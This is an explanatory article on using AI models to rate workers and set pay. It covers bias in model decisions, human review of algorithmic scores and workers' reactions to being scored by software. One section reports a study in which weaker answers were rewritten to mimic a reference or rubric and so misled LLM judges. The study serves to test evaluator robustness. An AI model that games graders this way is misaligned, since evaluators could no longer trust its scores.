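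Human managers are the natural comparison for merit pay. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) tested whether managers favour men more when an organisation promotes itself as meritocratic. According to Quartz, the 445 participants, all with management experience, read employees' performance reviews and divided a bonus pool among them. Two employees, Michael and Patricia, had identical records. Managers who read that the company paid for performance alone gave Michael $46 more than Patricia, while those whose description of the company did not mention fairness gave Patricia $51 more than Michael. Castilla's explanation is that people who believe a system is fair check their own judgement less.

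He had seen a related pattern in a real company, where women, ethnic minorities and immigrants received smaller merit bonuses than White men with the same job, supervisor and performance score, according to MIT Sloan's *What is a meritocracy paradox?*. Different managers set the scores and the pay. Such a firm could use a perfectly fair model to set the scores and still pay people unequally.

Castilla has since run an experiment with a thousand AI agents, according to *KI bei Lohnentscheiden* (2026), a commentary by the management trainer Katja Unkel in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. Unkel concludes overall that both managers and AI can put women and Black people at a disadvantage in bonuses and pay recommendations. A commentary is much weaker evidence than the experiment itself. The size of any gap, the models involved and the wording of their instructions all matter, as the opposite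 results for promotion and salary advice show. Castilla's explanation may not apply to AI, because it concerns people's confidence in their own fairness. A model could produce the same gap for another reason, such as patterns in its training text.

### The order of the files

Rozado also found that the order of people in the prompt influenced the models' choices. In the favourable gender scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. The effect was much weaker or absent when the chosen person would lose something, and some models did not show it.

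If order had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Suppose a model automatically chooses the first person in a share *s* of decisions and bases the rest on the documents, which favour the first person half the time. Then *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2 = 0.572, so *s* is 0.144. On that assumption, the order of the files determines about one decision in seven. The figure covers mortgages, organ transplants and other choices as well as promotions, so it may be higher or lower for promotions alone.

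This complicates Rilke and Sliwka's advice to rate employees in groups. Their model rated job applications more accurately that way, but files in a group have to be presented in some order, which could affect the ratings. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when they compared two résumés but came closer to equal treatment when they rated each résumé separately. Comparing people can therefore make ratings more accurate but also more open to irrelevant influences.

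Rozado recommends repeating each decision with the files in random order and averaging the results. Suppose the first of five files gains 0.2 points on average. Over many random orders, each file comes first a fifth of the time, so every worker gains 0.04 points and nobody has an advantage. Also changing which workers are rated together would reduce the effect of being rated beside strong or weak colleagues. But shuffling does not remove the effect of a name, because the name stays with the file.

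### When extra material helps and misleads

An employer may try to improve a model's ratings by giving it a list of criteria, an example of excellent work or background information. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how such material affects models that judge text. The models scored answers to questions, creative writing and fictional dialogue. The study involved no workers, but employers use criteria and examples in much the same way.

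The main test used 1,056 pairs of answers across 12 kinds of task, and one answer in each pair was known to be better. Six models scored the answers, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria (a *rubric*). Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the weaker answers to share features with the reference or the rubric, without changing their meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Unlike DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of working before it answers.

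| Model | Reference answer supplied? | Original pairs | Weaker answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.2% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 74.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 72.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 72.9% | 59.8% |

The reference answer made all six models more accurate on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, and less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Most of the lost accuracy came from the rewriting, which lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 9.5 points without the reference and by 15.9 points with it. Rubrics raised and lowered accuracy by smaller amounts.

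Li and colleagues then looked for biases in 400 harder samples of mathematics, creative writing and role-play. One was *solution fixation*, in which a judge favours work that resembles the reference over work that is good in a different way. They rewrote stories to resemble the reference and counted how often the score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, this happened in 53% of cases, compared with 8% for stories that were not rewritten. With GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, the figures were 19% and 4%.

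If appraisals work similarly, the example an employer supplies could matter a lot. Suppose a call centre gives its model a sample review of an outstanding adviser who handled 60 calls a day. An adviser who took 35 difficult calls and solved them all might then score badly for not resembling the sample. Employees who learn the sample's recurring phrases could also repeat them in their self-assessments, much as the rewritten answers copied features of the reference.

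Rubrics also tended to make judges overlook unlisted qualities and give similar scores on every criterion, even when the work was weaker on some. Psychologists call the second tendency a *halo effect*. Both were more common in creative writing than in role-play, where judges deducted points for specific faults. The first could make an employer's model miss relevant circumstances. If the rubric lists speed, accuracy and courtesy, the model may give no credit for training a colleague, even though the training is in the file.

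Models also missed faults when they checked a long list of criteria at once. Li and colleagues prepared dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults, each linked to a criterion. When a model checked all the criteria together, it found at most about 15 faults. Checking one criterion at a time removed that limit, but the models then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. An employer who splits an appraisal into 20 separate questions might therefore catch more real problems but also record a false one against a worker who did nothing wrong.

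Li and colleagues rewrote answers to mislead the judges, so the size of these effects does not predict how often ordinary reviews go wrong. Still, the reasoning models were usually both more accurate and more easily misled by extra material. An employer should not assume that a model with better overall results will also use extra material better.

Review files also contain other people's opinions. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* quotes an employers' lawyer who warned that if the input to an evaluation is flawed, every later decision "inherits that bias". The article also warns that an AI tool may fail to disregard biased feedback. A manager who knows that two colleagues have quarrelled may discount what one writes about the other, but a model can do so only if the quarrel appears in its documents.

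### How to recover the weights

Cornell professor John McCarthy says in Idaho Business Review's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026) that the people who use an AI system may not know how it works. A model asked to explain a rating generates more text, which may leave out whatever influenced the score. A *factorial experiment* avoids this problem. The tester writes a version for each combination of several facts, has the model rate every version, and compares the average ratings.

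Take the courier who delivered 14 parcels an hour instead of the usual 18. The tester keeps the parcel data the same and changes three facts. The file either mentions the closed bridges or does not, it either mentions protected leave the month before or does not, and it comes either first or last in the group. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Suppose the model gives these average ratings out of 5:

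| Circumstances in the file | File listed first | File listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Protected leave only | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Closed bridges only | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Both | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The four versions with closed bridges average 3.3 and the other four average 2.8, so the closure has a weight of +0.5. The same comparison gives −0.3 for the leave and +0.2 for being listed first. The model adjusted for the bridges, but it also lowered the courier's rating for protected leave and raised it for being listed first, neither of which is relevant.

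The table also contains an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one fact depends on another. The closure adds 0.6 when the file does not mention leave but only 0.4 when it does. In equation form, with each letter equal to 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is not,

rating = 2.8 + 0.6 × *closure* − 0.2 × *leave* + 0.2 × *first* − 0.2 × *closure* × *leave*.

The last term is the interaction. A tester who changed only one fact at a time would never see it.

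Averaging across contexts can hide bias, as Castilla and Benard's experiment shows. Over the two descriptions of the company combined, the gap averaged only $2.50 in Patricia's favour, which would look like almost no gender bias. The main finding was that the gap shifted by $97 from one description to the other. Employers often include a statement of company values in the instructions they give a model, so it makes sense to test names both with and without that statement.

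A factorial test also needs fewer ratings than changing one fact at a time, because every rating contributes to the estimate of every weight. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same prompt. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.6, ten ratings of each of the eight versions let the tester compare 40 ratings with 40 others, and each weight has a standard error of 0.13. An order effect of 0.2 could then easily be chance. With 100 ratings of each version, or 800 in total, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the effect is clear. Changing one fact at a time would take 1,600 ratings to reach the same precision, 400 for the plain file and 400 for each of the three changes.

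However, 800 ratings of one courier's file show only how the model treats that file. The tester needs many files, from both strong and weak workers, because an influence may matter mainly in borderline cases. The salary study had some of this variety. It covered three occupations and two ages, and men received higher recommendations than women in all six combinations. Researchers can also give people and models the same test. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* compares human and AI recruiters this way to find out what drives their job referrals, though referrals are again a hiring decision.

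Some facts, such as position in the list or the male cue that added $2,408, should have no weight, so any clear effect is a fault. A relevant circumstance should have some weight, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Suppose further tests show that the fall from 18 parcels an hour to 14 lowers the courier's rating by one point. Past closures have reduced output by about 3.5 parcels an hour, or seven-eighths of the four-parcel shortfall, so a full allowance would add back about 0.9 points. The model's +0.5 would then be in the right direction but too small.

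Rilke and Sliwka's typing data could provide such a benchmark because the workers' true percentages are known. A researcher could include the sampled page's time limit in only half the prompts. If the model uses the information well, a score of 30% on a 17-second page should earn more than 36, the same score on a 25-second page should earn less, and the average error should fall. The researcher would have to repeat the test for each model an employer might use, because a larger or later model might weigh the same facts differently from GPT-5-mini.

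## Does a manager's review put the missing context back?

A depot manager who remembers the closed bridges can cancel the warning beside the courier's name. This is *human review*, in which a person examines an automated evaluation and has the power to change it. Several laws rely on it as a safeguard. It helps the courier only if the manager knows about the bridges, sees that the score didn't account for them and is willing to act.

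### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the courier's case, the manager must be able to withdraw the warning, know that it is wrong, be in a fit state to judge it and want to get it right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that a manager who is too tired to concentrate lacks self-control in this sense.

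To tell whether a score is wrong, a manager needs to know both what happened during the worker's week and how the software calculated the score. If the software already allows for road closures, a manager who doesn't know this might add back another 3.5 parcels an hour for the bridges, making an ordinary week look excellent. In the OECD's survey, 27% of managers who used algorithmic management tools said they could not follow the tools' logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Even so, 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, though the survey did not check whether they were right.

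Reviewers also need time. A manager with 40 warnings to review in half an hour has 45 seconds for each, which is enough to click "approve" but not to phone a courier. An Amsterdam appeal court described one platform's human review as little more than symbolic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers working under a throughput target should not suffer in their careers for overriding the system, and that they should train on cases it is known to have got wrong.

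### When managers drop a low score

*Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell* (The Accounting Review, 2026), by UNSW accounting professor Kerry Humphreys with Fangbin Lin and Mandy Cheng, examines when managers follow an algorithm's rating. UNSW BusinessThink describes the study in *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* In the experiment, 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating. They also varied what the manager could adjust: nothing, the final score, or the weights the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

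About 60% of managers used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, an earlier conference version of the study, attributes the difference to managers' wish to protect their relationship with the subordinate.

Managers who were allowed to change the final score were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who could adjust nothing. The researchers attribute this to distrust, since a manager who can change a 2 to a 3 still does not know why the algorithm produced the 2.

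Letting managers change the weights worked better. With that option, 63% used the low rating, which closed the gap. Managers' sense that they understood the algorithm mattered, rather than how long they had experimented with it or how much autonomy they felt they had. Managers accepted high ratings about as often regardless of what they could adjust.

If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 40 managers. A difference of 21 percentage points between two such groups has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The experiment measured whether managers used the rating, not whether it was right. Since the employee was hypothetical, no manager could remember something the algorithm had missed, such as a closed bridge. In a real depot, some managers who reject a low score could be making a fair allowance rather than being lenient.

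Adjusting the weights can also raise the courier's score without taking the bridges into account. Suppose the software gives the courier 2 out of 5 for speed and 5 for customer ratings. With equal weights the overall score is 3.5, but if the manager gives customer ratings 80% of the weight, it rises to 4.4. A manager who simply likes the courier could make the same change. It would be safer to let managers propose a new weight, or a new input for road closures, that would then apply to every courier at the depot.

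### Approving too readily and overriding for favourites

Review can fail because managers approve whatever the software recommends, or because they override it mainly to help certain people. Most of the evidence on the first failure in personnel decisions comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people assessed candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that favoured particular racial groups. Reviewers followed biased recommendations as much as 90% of the time (Norton, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, 2026). They may have read the résumés, but their review rarely removed the bias. A manager appraising a familiar colleague has more independent knowledge and might agree with the software less often.

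Another hiring experiment found much less agreement. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some chose alone, while others had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account or from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had. The HR professionals earned more if the applicant they hired had done better at an arithmetic task.

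The participants followed the fair and discriminatory AIs about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected who they chose. They favoured women without AI and men with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The reviewers therefore passed on some of the software's bias and added some of their own.

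Numbers can also influence a manager more than the manager intends. *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation* (Dai, Kuang and Tang, 2018) reports two appraisal experiments in which objective measures swayed evaluators more than subjective ones did, even though the evaluators did not consider them more important. A parcel count might likewise outweigh a manager's memory of the bridges.

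School grading is a different field, but it allows a test with a known right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist made clear that the work deserved an 8 in some cases and a 2 in others. The researchers randomly labelled the proposed mark as a colleague's or an AI's. When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the 5 ended up about 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, and the AI label widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference.

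These teachers let harsh AI marks stand, whereas the managers in Humphreys' study tended to reject low ratings. One possible reason is that the teachers were marking a stranger's work and would never have to face the pupil. If so, a reviewer in head office may approve too many harsh scores, while a supervisor who works beside the courier may reject too many fair ones. Neither study tested this. Some of the teachers also said that AI could not take account of a pupil's illness or family circumstances, which a reviewer in head office would not know about either.

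Evidence of favouritism in appraisals comes mostly from workplaces where managers gave ratings without an algorithm. CSULB's *The Role of Supervisor Incentives* found that supervisors at a large car dealership in Taiwan gave higher subjective ratings to subordinates they had worked with longer, and lower ratings to those further from them in age. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) found that employees of an online retailer gave higher ratings to colleagues who were rating them in return. Some of these differences could be deserved, since people who work together for years may get better at it. The American Accounting Association reports that subjective evaluations predict later promotions and performance despite supervisors' biases, so discarding them would lose information.

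Managers may also fail to use discretion where workers need it most. *When should managers use discretion*, a researcher's summary of work on pay adjustments, reports that managers are often least likely to adjust when measures are noisy and affected by factors outside the employee's control. Shared bonus pools are one cause. If ten couriers share a fixed €5,000 and the manager gives one of them an extra €90 for the bridges, the other nine lose €10 each. The manager may decide not to make the adjustment because nine couriers would complain instead of one.

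Some managers leave the score alone and try to soften its effects. *Orchestrating Friendship Within a Firm* (Kessinger, 2021) describes middle managers who gave staff emotional support and shared personal stories to make algorithmic evaluation easier to bear. Doing so had unintended downsides for the managers themselves. Such support might help the courier through a bad week, but the warning would stay on the courier's record.

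### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Overriding the software replaces its score with a manager's opinion, so the value of review depends on how good such opinions are. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one data set and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Because several people rated the same person, the researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from each rater's own habits.

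| Source of variation in ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder came mainly from differences between the perspectives of bosses and subordinates.

These figures describe differences between ratings, so they do not mean that 62% of any one rating is wrong. They came from ratings meant to help managers develop, and people may rate differently when pay is at stake. Still, the figures suggest that a single person's rating often reflects the rater more than the worker.

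Averaging several raters helps if their tendencies are independent. In the first data set, performance accounts for 21 parts of the variation, and rater tendencies and random error together account for 73. Leaving out the small remainder, the share of variation that reflects performance in an average of *k* raters is

21 ÷ (21 + 73 ÷ *k*).

That is 22% for one rater and 54% for four. But if only one of the four knew about the bridges, averaging would also reduce that person's correction to a quarter of its size.

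Later researchers disputed parts of this picture. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all*, argued that earlier studies had used misspecified statistical models, which hid systematic differences between groups of raters, such as bosses and peers. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that such differences may be equally valid views of performance rather than bias. For example, a manager's boss may see results while a subordinate sees how the manager treats people. Dierdorff and Surface (2007), in *Placing Peer Ratings in Context*, followed peer ratings of 740 people through three situations and found that both the situation and performance systematically affected the ratings.

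Some of the 62% attributed to individual raters' tendencies could also be knowledge that only one rater had, but the statistical method cannot show how much. If only one of the two bosses knew about the closed bridges and raised all of the courier's ratings to account for them, the method would count the increase as a rater effect.

### Ways to organise the review

An employer can ask for the manager's judgement before or after showing the software's score. Research on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, supports asking first. The Greek teachers stayed close to the mark they saw, regardless of who was said to have proposed it. In appraisals, managers may lean towards an employee's self-rating if they see it before rating the employee themselves, according to Harvard Kennedy School's account of research by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal.

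Suppose the manager would have given the courier a 4, but sees the software's 2 and settles on a 3. Nobody can then tell how much the manager allowed for the bridges. If the manager records the 4 and the reason for it before seeing the software's score, a third person can look into the disagreement. This takes longer because the manager has to judge workers the software might never have flagged, so an employer might do this only for decisions about pay or dismissal.

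Written reasons for overrides also let others check the decision later. A colleague can compare "bridges closed" with the city's list of closures but has little to check "good attitude" against. Having to give reasons might discourage overrides meant to make the manager look skilled. In a theoretical model by Weitzner (2024), less skilled workers override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, because following it would make them look unskilled. However, if only overrides require a written reason, approving is quicker, and busy managers will probably do it more often. The employer could counter this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. Managers also need to know which reasons count, and participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for better guidance on when to override.

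A statement from the worker can supply context that both the software and the manager lack, such as a detour on the manager's day off. It works best as a statement of facts, because asking workers to rate themselves may introduce a new inequality. Women give themselves lower ratings, and women of colour lower ones still, as Iris Bohnet explained in Harvard Gazette's *Why self appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025). "The Mill Street bridge was closed from Monday to Friday" is less open to this problem than "I deserve a 4", although some workers will still be more willing than others to write anything.

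Some employers use a *calibration committee*, in which managers compare their ratings and agree on changes. UNSW BusinessThink suggests that such committees could complement adjustable weights, but the evidence on them is discouraging. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* found that supervisors use these committees strategically, and that their incentives help predict which supervisors' employees gain and which lose. In a doctoral experiment, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, a committee made ratings of low performers more lenient, although guidance on distributing the ratings weakened that effect.

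Humphreys recommends that organisations look for patterns of selective override, and Gaudeul and colleagues also call for reviews of overrides. Such an audit has to compare workers in similar circumstances. Suppose a depot's software gives low scores to 100 long-serving couriers and 100 new ones, and managers raise some of them:

| | Long-serving couriers | New couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Route affected by the bridges | 32 of 40 raised (80%) | 16 of 20 raised (80%) |
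| Other routes | 6 of 60 raised (10%) | 8 of 80 raised (10%) |
| All low scores | 38 of 100 raised (38%) | 24 of 100 raised (24%) |

Managers treated long-serving and new couriers alike on each kind of route. The bottom row looks like favouritism towards the long-serving couriers because more of them had to cross the river. If managers had raised the scores of 32 of the 40 long-serving couriers on the affected routes but only 8 of the 20 new ones, the table would have pointed to a real problem. The auditor can find such a problem only if the records include the low scores that managers left unchanged as well as the ones they raised.

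## How do workers react to being judged by software?

A courier may resent being judged by software even after a manager cancels a mistaken warning. Researchers have studied such reactions mostly by asking people how fair an evaluation seems. More recently, they have measured how people work when they know software will grade the result.

### Why algorithmic judgement seems unfair

Much of this research builds on *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, in which Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argued that people expect an algorithm to reduce a person's qualities to numbers and then to ignore the setting that gives those numbers meaning. They called the second step *decontextualisation*, which here means judging a worker by measures without considering the circumstances in which the work was done.

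In one experiment, 199 people recruited online read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Some read that an algorithm chose the workers, and others that division managers did. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's decisions 4.21 on average, and the managers' 4.92. They thought the algorithm took more factors into account, about 7.5 compared with 6. But they thought it gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and attitude, and this belief helped to explain the lower fairness ratings.

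The effect was much smaller in the largest experiment, in which 1,654 employees of a private university read about a possible new process for deciding raises, pay cuts, promotions and layoffs. The average fairness rating was 3.35 for an algorithm and 3.52 for a human resources team. If ratings follow the normal curve, there is about a 53% chance that a random reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the algorithm version, compared with 64% in the first experiment. What the process measured mattered slightly more than who ran it. Processes based on figures such as hours worked averaged 3.30, and those based on qualities such as leadership averaged 3.58. All these averages, including the one for the human team, are below the scale's midpoint of 4.

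In another of the experiments, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees record a video explaining what they achieved and what obstacles they overcame. Even with this context, the students rated the review as less fair when an algorithm conducted it (3.87) than when a manager did (4.35), and they expected the algorithm to be worse at putting the facts in context. A courier may therefore doubt that a statement about the closed bridges will help if only software reads it.

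Human review may do little to change this impression. In one experiment, 189 people judged ways of setting bonuses. They considered processes that started with an algorithm less fair than those that started with people, even though one of the algorithmic versions let staff adjust the result by up to 10%. But each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the adjustment.

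The purpose of the monitoring also matters. The Ladders described Emily Zitek's four experiments, which involved about 1,200 people. Zitek reports that people like tracking technology they can learn from, but object when an evaluation comes "straight from the data" and they cannot add context.

Making the software more accurate doesn't necessarily stop workers from objecting to it. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) compared equally accurate and equally biased risk assessments and found that people thought less of those attributed to an algorithm. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) describes a rapid review of nine studies of performance evaluation. The AI systems consistently improved technical aspects of the assessments, but employees did not automatically see the results as fairer.

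### When workers prefer software

Some workers have good reason to want less context in their evaluations. For *Employee Preferences for Human-driven versus Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems* (2021), Bol, Brown and LaViers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine selling robots for a company that pays a monthly bonus. Participants voted on who should evaluate them, from 1 (strongly prefer a human) to 5 (strongly prefer AI). The human and the AI would have the same information. Participants earned $2 plus up to 30 cents for answering check questions correctly, and their votes did not affect their pay.

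The first experiment varied how stable the business was. The analysis included the 124 of 150 participants who correctly remembered which conditions they had read about. The average vote was 2.93 when business conditions were normal and 2.43 when the pandemic had disrupted them. Participants in the unstable setting worried more that AI would not fairly consider their circumstances, but their worries about a human manager did not clearly change. Even in the stable setting, the average was slightly below the neutral score of 3, so participants were nearly indifferent to AI rather than keen on it.

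In both experiments, people who said they had experienced discrimination at work were more favourable to AI. In the second, which had 155 participants, some imagined working remotely and others imagined sharing an office with their manager. Past discrimination clearly affected votes only in the remote group.

Social intelligence, which the second experiment measured with a 21-item questionnaire, showed the opposite pattern. Participants in the lower half averaged 3.37, a preference for AI, and those in the upper half averaged 2.44. Social intelligence made a difference only in the shared office, where a socially skilled employee has more chances to impress the manager, though the evidence that the two settings differed was marginal (*p* = 0.06). A later version of the paper, *Employee Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems in a Post-COVID-19 Workplace*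 (2023), reports the same pattern from the same two experiments, so it is not a replication.

These preferences correspond to the two errors an evaluator can make. Someone whose market has just collapsed worries that the evaluator will overlook it, and someone who has faced discrimination worries that the evaluator will be influenced by something irrelevant. But people may also choose whichever evaluator is likely to favour them, so a preference for a human manager is weak evidence that the manager is fair. The University of New Hampshire's *How Do Employees Feel About AI-driven Performance Evaluations?* (2025) reports Yunshil Cha's finding that employees who expected a supervisor to be biased against them were more likely to prefer AI, while those who expected the bias to help them preferred the supervisor.

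Expecting bias may also affect how hard people work. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business described experiments by Jason Brown in which participants from underrepresented groups worked harder when a firm used AI instead of a manager to evaluate them, but white men did not.

### What happens to the work

For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 Americans through the online platform Prolific to write captions for 20 photographs. About half learned that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the others that a graduate student would. Both groups were told that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph within their group. Since 30% of captions would earn the bonus however strict the grader was, beliefs about leniency should not have affected effort.

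ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every caption, whichever evaluator its writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

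People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote 22 more characters on average, in less time. The student graders gave them slightly higher grades, but mainly because the students liked long captions. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to a student's grade and 0.5 to ChatGPT's, so the extra 22 characters added about 0.22 and 0.11 points. Without those points, this group's average grade from the students falls to 4.85, below the other group's 4.97, and its average from ChatGPT falls to 5.94, compared with 6.32. In the full analysis, captions of the same length were 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower in quality when people expected AI evaluation.

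This doesn't mean that the captions were worse overall, since the two kinds of grader disagreed about that. Adjusting for length also has a drawback, because the evaluator affected how much people wrote. Two people who wrote captions of equal length for different evaluators may therefore not be similar writers.

Pasting is a sign that someone used an outside tool, such as a chatbot, although people can also paste their own words. Almog and colleagues found that 26 participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. They account for roughly three-quarters or more of all pasted captions. About ten more habitual pasters in one group would produce the whole difference between the groups, so the doubling is less certain than it might seem from thousands of captions. Pasting does not explain the lower quality, because the student graders preferred captions with pasted text.

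One possible explanation is that praise from a person means more. Participants rated how happy a high grade would make them, apart from the money, and the average was 4.41 out of 5 with a human evaluator and 4.09 with ChatGPT. An employer might accept some loss of quality to save money. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, not counting programming time, and $6,480 with the students.

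Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, studied work that people might do for its own sake. They asked 2,280 Americans on Prolific, who were paid $2 to take part, whether they would also volunteer for a charitable task. The 1,491 who agreed wrote a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some expected a group of people to judge their message, and others expected an AI to judge it. Separately, some received performance pay of one cent for each point their message scored on a 100-point scale, plus $10 if it was among the best 20.

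Volunteers with performance pay spent about 23 seconds less on the message when AI was the judge, a marginally significant difference. Without performance pay, the difference was only 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance. The effect was larger among volunteers who cared less about food shortages than the median participant. AI evaluation reduced their writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and 40 seconds with it, or 12% to 14%. More committed volunteers showed no detectable change. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have found it by trying many subgroups.

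Performance pay increased effort under both evaluators, but it did not remove the effect of AI evaluation. Among the less committed volunteers without performance pay, AI evaluation also lowered message quality, as judged by a separate group of people, by 3.5 points out of 100. It also reduced the time they spent on an optional task, writing hashtags, by 16%.

The volunteers considered AI less fair, less transparent and, above all, less able to recognise an effective message than human judges. They rated this ability about one point lower for AI on a scale from 0 to 10. Adjusting for this belief reduced the loss of writing time among less committed volunteers from 41 seconds to 31, while adjusting for perceived fairness or transparency made less difference. Doubts about AI's competence may therefore explain about a quarter of the effect, but most of it remains unexplained. Even this estimate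 is uncertain because the experiment did not vary those doubts directly.

Having an AI judge more as a person would may not improve how workers react to it. Abel and colleagues told some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. The volunteers believed this and became more likely to expect emotional language to earn a good rating. But they did not consider the AI any fairer or more effective, or work harder. A week later, even volunteers who had received good ratings still had less confidence in AI judges than in human ones.

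*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, by contrast, found that workers did not lose motivation under AI managers, even though the AI managers paid less. The workers tried to produce an iron pickaxe in a game-like task. Human managers gave the top rating, "advanced", in 46% of their evaluations, while an AI following set rules gave it in 1%. Workers may have had less reason to doubt the AI's competence because progress towards a pickaxe is easier to measure than the emotional force of a fundraising message. No experiment has yet tested that explanation by giving the same workers both kinds of task.

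### Signals, games and log-offs

People who work under a score for months can learn what raises it, but they may also guess. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people in candidate selection presented themselves as more analytical when they expected AI to assess them, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical qualities. If employees do the same in appraisals, a courier who expects software to ignore an afternoon spent calming angry customers might leave it out of a self-assessment and list delivery statistics instead, so the software would have no record of it to assess.

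Warehouse workers have more direct experience of their scores. The Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson studied called their ways of handling the tracking system "tricks". The researchers compare these tricks to the *work games* that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described after working in an aeronautics factory. Workers there made a contest of beating their quotas, which relieved the boredom and gave them some satisfaction, but also increased the factory's output. Similarly, a warehouse picker who races to beat yesterday's rate may make the shift pass faster while shipping more boxes for Amazon.

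Cheon and Erickson therefore treat resistance and consent as compatible. They distinguish resistance with active consent, with passive consent, and without consent. An employer could mistake workers' enthusiastic game for approval of the rate, and an outside critic could mistake it for rebellion. Ride-hailing drivers show a similar mixture. A 2024 study by Cameron, summarised in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, found that some drivers follow the app's nudges while others manipulate the data they give it. Both tactics make drivers feel skilled and in control, which keeps them working towards the platform's goals.

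*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how food couriers resist. Some swap accounts or use fake GPS devices to work outside their assigned zones. Others act together by logging off at the same time, riding through a city in protest, or collecting food and refusing to deliver it. Some do nothing despite their frustration, often because they depend on the platform for income and fear sanctions, so visible resistance is a poor measure of how many workers object.

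To learn how platforms respond to workers' tactics, Dasgupta and colleagues conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described a cycle in which they notice a tactic, decide what it means and then act, sometimes by changing the system. When workers exploit a gap and the platform closes it, they have in effect helped to make the system stricter. For example, if ten couriers fake their location, the platform might require a photograph at every pickup, which would give couriers who never faked anything an extra task and less freedom.

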